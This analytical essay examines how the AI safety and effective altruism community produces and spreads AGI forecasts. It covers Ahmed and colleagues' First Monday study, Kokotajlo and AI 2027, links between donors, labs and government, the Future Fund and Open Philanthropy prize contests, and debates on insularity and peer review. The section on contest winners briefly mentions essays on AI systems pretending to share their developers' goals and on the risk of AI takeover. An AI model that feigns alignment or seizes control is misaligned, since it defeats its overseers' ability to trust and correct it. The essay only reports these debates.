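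The paper examines four sites where the community forms and passes on its ideas: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. It opens with an imaginary student who moves through several of them. She joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows debates on the forums and decides to work on AI risk. She then takes a job building language models and reads safety papers from the forums in her spare time. Ahmed and colleagues say this resembles a path real people take, but the example is invented, so it can't show how common that path is.

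In their account, forecasting produces claims about AI and also helps hold the community together. Predicting an early date for AGI makes the problem look urgent, which attracts donors and recruits, some of whom go on to make forecasts of their own. Ahmed told Overthink that the community also has its own think tanks and polling organisations, whose figures on how many people fear AI reach journalists and policymakers. She didn't consider this an abuse, since other groups have long used such institutions in the same way.

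This cycle could keep going whether the forecasts were right or wrong. Climate projections also draw students and money into climate science, but that doesn't show whether the projections are accurate. Speaking in 2024, Ahmed wondered what people who expected either disaster or utopia within three to five years would say when the time was up. Those forecasts come due between 2027 and 2029. The AI 2027 team, at least, has already revised its dates in public.

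A study like this also can't easily show what caused the community to grow. Ahmed told Overthink that the community's ideas would not have shot to public attention without hundreds of millions of dollars from its philanthropies. She also said in the interview that ChatGPT had suddenly alarmed people who had been on the fringes and skeptical. The community kept growing after FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, so its growth didn't depend on continued support from FTX's Future Fund. But ChatGPT came out that same month and other donors were still giving, so the timing can't separate the effect of their money from the effect of the technology.

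The starting point may have affected the findings too. People who receive money from the same donor are likely to know each other, so a team that begins with a donor's grants will probably find a closer network than one that begins with, say, everyone who has forecast AGI on Metaculus. Ahmed was also interested in grantees from outside the circle. In an interview with Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, she described computer science professors who used Future Fund money to take a semester off teaching and didn't look into the donor's ideology. The funder's network therefore included people outside the community that shared its beliefs.

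People also join for reasons other than the arguments. Ahmed kept meeting people who wore effective altruism merchandise and told her they didn't agree with all the ideas but liked the community. Someone like that may pick up the community's usual AGI date from friends without weighing the evidence. Her anecdotes don't show how many members are like this. Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, announced a talk on two projects, one about the community's culture and one about how alignment researchers work. Some of the interviews Ahmed mentions on the podcasts may come from the second project, so they shouldn't automatically count as evidence for the First Monday paper.

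The paper itself came out of a close circle. Jenna Burrell, who edited the special issue with Jacob Metcalf, told Hendrix that she had asked around for papers about power in AI that hadn't found a publisher. The authors then reviewed each other's work. Metcalf called this "supportive" peer review, and said that earlier reviewers had found several of the papers too negative or too quick to generalise. He thought those reviewers were protecting their field from criticism. He may be right, but authors in AI safety could say the same about hostile referees. The study may still be right, but sympathetic colleagues are less likely than strangers to ask for rival explanations.

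### Forum writers in laboratories and government

Kokotajlo's career is one of the clearest cases of a forum forecaster joining an AI company. In 2021 he posted *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story about AI, on LessWrong. Scott Alexander later wrote that, apart from some garbled details, it could pass for a history of the next four years. OpenAI hired Kokotajlo for its policy team about a year after the post. Alexander implies that the post caught the company's attention, which is plausible, though the order of events doesn't prove it.

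Joining OpenAI also made Kokotajlo less free to speculate in public, and forum readers heard less from him for about two years. He had promised a sequel about 2027 and later years, but it appeared only after he left in mid-2024 and founded the AI Futures Project.

The members of his new team had different kinds of influence. According to the Astral Codex Ten Podcast, Thomas Larsen had been executive director of the Center for AI Policy, which advises politicians of both American parties. Romeo Dean had led a student AI safety group at Harvard. Jonas Vollmer worked for a venture capital firm that had invested early in Anthropic, and Alexander volunteered to help with writing and publicity. The investment is a possible conflict of interest, but it is hard to say which way it would bias a forecast. A vivid account of powerful AI might attract investors to Anthropic or persuade governments to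 restrain it.

Christiano left OpenAI and founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit where METR began as a project. He then became head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Transformer adds that his wife is a senior adviser on AI at Coefficient Giving, and that METR has hired people from Coefficient Giving, 80,000 Hours and another donor organisation with ties to effective altruism. These links help explain how an argument could get from a forum to a government office in a few conversations, but they don't show that any particular forecast did. Christiano was also a leading alignment researcher, so the government had good reasons to hire him whatever he thought about takeoff speed.

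Donors also pay to place people in government. Metcalf told Hendrix that effective altruist and longtermist non-profits spend $10 million a year on fellowships in Congress, and asked how many other views of AI this crowds out. To answer his question, a researcher would have to compare offices that had a fellow with similar offices that applied but didn't get one. Even then, a fellow might change which experts a politician meets without changing any vote.

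### Readers in politics and the press

AI 2027 reached politicians partly through the press. Ross Douthat, a New York Times columnist, interviewed Kokotajlo on his podcast in May 2025. Later that month, Vice President JD Vance told Douthat that he had read the scenario, though he had not listened to the interview. Asked whether the United States might pause AI development if it became too dangerous, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. He clearly understood the question about a race in AI 2027, but he didn't say that the scenario had changed his mind about when AGI would arrive or what to do about it.

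The community also has its own ways of reaching the public. 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers, made the AI 2027 forecast the subject of the first video on its new channel. Some viewers might later come to the organisation for advice about jobs in AI safety. This is close to the cycle that Ahmed and colleagues describe, though it could only operate if viewers changed their plans.

Some vocabulary from online forums has reached the US Senate. Hendrix mentioned that Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, asked everyone in the room at one of his AI forums for their "p(doom)". The term spread from online discussions among people worried about AI, so its use is better evidence of a route from online forums to the Senate than general concern about AI would be. But people can ask for a probability without believing the answer, and critics of AI safety were also invited to Schumer's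 forums.

Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, saw a sign of the community's political influence in a bipartisan Senate group's plan for AI policy. The plan included a section called "Safeguarding Against AI Risks", although most headlines were about its emphasis on innovation. The link is weaker than in Schumer's case, since senators could have got the idea of guarding against risks from companies, constituents or the news.

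Ahmed thinks this influence has a downside. She told Overthink that fears of people using AI to build biological weapons had shaped an executive order on AI and taken energy away from more ordinary regulation. Policymakers have limited time, so this could happen, but showing that it did would require a specific example, such as a rule on hiring algorithms that officials were ready to write and then dropped. Worry about the worst cases might also make officials more willing to regulate AI in general.

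### Paying people to change a funder's mind

The fourth site Ahmed and colleagues studied was prize competitions. Two of these competitions are unusually relevant to AI forecasts because donors offered money for arguments that could change their own views. In September 2022, the Future Fund published its probabilities on three questions and offered between $15,000 and $1.5 million for arguments that changed them. The table shows how far an argument had to move each probability to win one of the larger prizes.

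| Question | Fund's probability | Prize if it fell below | Prize if it rose above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will AGI arrive by 2043? | 20% | 10% | 45% |
| Will AGI arrive by 2100? | 60% | 30% | – |
| If AGI arrives by 2070, will loss of control over it cause an existential catastrophe? | 15% | 7% | 35% |

If the chance of AGI rises steadily from 20% in 2043 to 60% in 2100, it is about 39% in 2070. Multiplying this by 15% gives a 5.8% chance that AGI arrives by 2070 and leads to such a catastrophe. With all three probabilities at their lower thresholds, the same calculation gives 1.4%. Someone who won prizes for lowering all three would have cut the risk estimate on which the fund was basing its grants by about three quarters.

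This design improved on an ordinary essay contest because the fund had said in advance what it believed and what would count as changing its mind. But it rewarded essays for how far they moved the fund's estimates, whether or not the move made them more accurate. If the true chance of AGI by 2043 was 20%, as the fund believed, the best essay would have left its estimate unchanged and won none of the large prizes, while a persuasive but mistaken essay could have won $500,000 or more. The fund was also the main judge of whether it had been persuaded, though it planned to have independent superforecasters check some of the entries and recommend prizes it had missed. The fund dissolved when FTX failed two months later, before it could award the prizes.

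Open Philanthropy ran a smaller contest in 2023 with $225,000 in prizes. It kept two of the questions, on whether AGI would arrive by 2043 and whether catastrophe would follow if AGI arrived by 2070. A panel of its staff judged the essays by how much they informed the panelists' thinking. An essay could win by changing a judge's probability, clarifying a concept or identifying a crux.

Two essays won first prizes of $50,000 each. In *AGI and the EMH*, Basil Halperin, Trevor Chow and Zachary Mazlish argued that because long-term real interest rates were low, investors did not seem to expect transformative AI within about 30 years. People who expect AI to make them rich soon, or to kill them, have less reason to save, so borrowers would have to offer higher rates to attract their money. A reader who accepts this argument defers to investors instead of forum writers, and has to ask whether investors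 had thought about AGI at all. Quintin Pope won the other prize for arguing that human evolution gives no reason to expect AI systems to break suddenly with the values they learned in training.

The four other winners shared $125,000. David Wheaton argued that AI systems are very unlikely, by default, to pretend to share their developers' goals. Zach Freitas-Groff estimated the risk of AI takeover from historical comparisons. Michael Cohen argued that AI trained to imitate people is probably safe. Alex Bates argued that allowing for uncertainty at every step makes a safe outcome more likely than the usual estimates suggest. Most of the winning essays challenged the case for early or very dangerous AI, although the donor that ran the contest spent heavily on addressing that danger.

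When Open Philanthropy announced the winners, it said that the judges did not endorse every argument or conclusion. They had sometimes liked an essay for clearly stating a position they rejected. The announcement gave no probabilities from before and after the contest, so it showed that the donor would pay for criticism but not that criticism had changed its forecasts or grants. Karnofsky later shortened his own timeline, the opposite of what the interest-rate argument would suggest, though he was reacting to years of further progress in AI. In the earlier dispute over biological anchors, too, nobody could name a grant that a critic had changed.

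Open Philanthropy could have learned more by asking each judge for a probability before they read an essay, again afterwards, and once more a year later. It could also have given the judges the essays in random order. If their estimates usually fell after they read Pope and hardly changed after they read Bates, that would be good evidence that Pope's argument had persuaded them.

### The charge of insularity

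Transformer's complaint about insularity begins with funding. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) has put more than $205 million into work on transformative AI since January 2024. A small circle of like-minded donors also funds many of the programmes that train alignment researchers. Researchers who depend on the same few donors may hesitate to publish a forecast that makes those donors' priorities look mistaken, even if nobody asks them to hold back.

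The field's funding has since become more varied. According to *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a LessWrong analysis of grants and publications, government money overtook philanthropy around 2023 in what had been "a one-donor field". National institutes in Britain, Canada and elsewhere now fund research, and investors have put about $268 million into safety start-ups. The complaint about shared donors therefore fits the early 2020s better than 2026. However, governments have hired people from the same community, such as Christiano, so the new funding won't necessarily bring different views.

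Transformer gives mechanistic interpretability, the study of how AI systems work internally, as an example of donors shaping research. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, blamed its popularity on the views of Anthropic's leaders and of associated grant-makers. But *A Genealogy of AI Safety* counts only about $1 million in grants for interpretability and finds that the field received 37 times as much scientific attention as that sum would predict, so grants alone can't explain its popularity. Hendrycks could still be right about Anthropic, because a company's spending on its own researchers isn't counted as grants.

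The social ties are just as close. Transformer reports that it would be hard to find an AI safety researcher in the San Francisco Bay Area without close friends, colleagues or partners in the same office or at a leading AI company. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was recruiting for a team, said he found it easier to hire people he already knew because he could just message them, while strangers needed vetting. Hiring acquaintances saves time, but a newcomer with dissenting views has to get through the vetting before anyone hears them.

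The evidence for a divide between fields is better. Across more than 6,000 papers, researchers in AI safety mostly work separately from those in AI ethics, which concentrates on present harms such as discrimination. Each field's own vocabulary adds to the distance. Most respondents to Field's survey, for instance, did not know the term "instrumental convergence". But specialists in every subject have their own terms and colleagues, and the divide doesn't show which group has the better forecasts.

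Some of the sharpest warnings come from forum members themselves. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach*, an EA Forum post, describes newcomers who are confused by the arguments for AI risk but leave believing the conclusions anyway. The author worries that they will do useless research because they have misunderstood the problem. The author also considers the opposite view, that people may do useful work without knowing for themselves why AI safety matters. That may be true of an engineer with a clear task, but it is less true of a forecaster, whose work consists of weighing the arguments.

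Ahmed raised the related problem of people hiding their connections. After she presented the paper at Princeton, the psychologist Molly Crockett asked whether the community had anything like the disclosure rules for research funded by the tobacco industry. Ahmed told Hendrix that the situation was closer to the opposite. She and her colleagues had seen forum members suggest omitting or playing down a project's links to effective altruism. Readers who don't know about such links can't allow for shared sources. Ahmed didn't say how many cases they had seen, and others in the field are open about their ties. Transformer, for example, discloses its funding.

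Critics also suspect that alarming forecasts spread further than dull ones. Suppose 100 forecasters publish dates, half before 2035 and half after, and people share each early date three times as often as each late one. Three quarters of the forecasts readers see will then be early, even if every forecaster was honest and nobody changed their mind. The success of AI 2027 fits this suspicion, but its technical supplement defended much the same dates and reached few people, so AI 2027 may have spread because it was written as a story. A fair test would compare early and late forecasts of similar length, style and authorship.

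It is much less clear that insularity has made AI forecasters agree. People who have spent years in contact through the same forums still publish very different dates, such as Barnett's median of 2045 and Lifland's 2027, though they define their milestones differently. This spread is good evidence that they don't conform completely, but it does little to rule out that they could share unstated assumptions, for instance that AI will eventually outperform people at nearly everything.

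### Would more peer review help?

*Against EA community received wisdom on practical questions* makes an insider's case for journals. Decision-makers can't become experts in every technical field, so they need an institution that checks the work for them. The author argues that many communities have looked for the best one, and nearly every academic discipline has ended up with peer review. Governments also rely on it when they can. The author doesn't think comment sections and vote counts can replace it.

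The argument has some force, because people who design institutions for finding the truth have had centuries to try alternatives. But peer review may also have spread because universities needed a way to decide whom to hire and promote, and that would make its spread weaker evidence that it catches errors. Transformer, which argues for more outside scrutiny of AI safety, describes how poorly peer review works in computer science. Reviewing is difficult and unpaid, and so many reviewers have used ChatGPT to do it that a leading machine-learning conference condemned the practice.

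Defenders of the forums point out that journals are slow and that an outsider can publish a criticism online the same day. The AI 2027 case supports both points, since a pseudonymous outsider found the bug and the authors paid him a bounty. But to be read, a critic who knows nobody in the field has to attract votes from a forum's regular readers or persuade one of them to pass the criticism on.

Most Americans believe that scientists act in the public interest, and Transformer also argues that AI safety researchers gave up some of that inherited trust when they left academic institutions. The speed of online publishing doesn't make up for this loss. A minister who doesn't know the author has fewer ways to judge a forecast on a blog than one in a journal, even though the two may be equally good.

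*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a compromise. It treats the First Monday study as a warning about "monoculture", a community in which everyone reasons alike, and notes that Ahmed and colleagues set no minimum standards for research. Its own code would make the informal habit of sharing work on forums a duty. Researchers would have to publish their materials, document their methods and disclose what they found when they looked for flaws in their own results. Outsiders could then check a claim without knowing anyone involved, if they had the time and a reason to do so.
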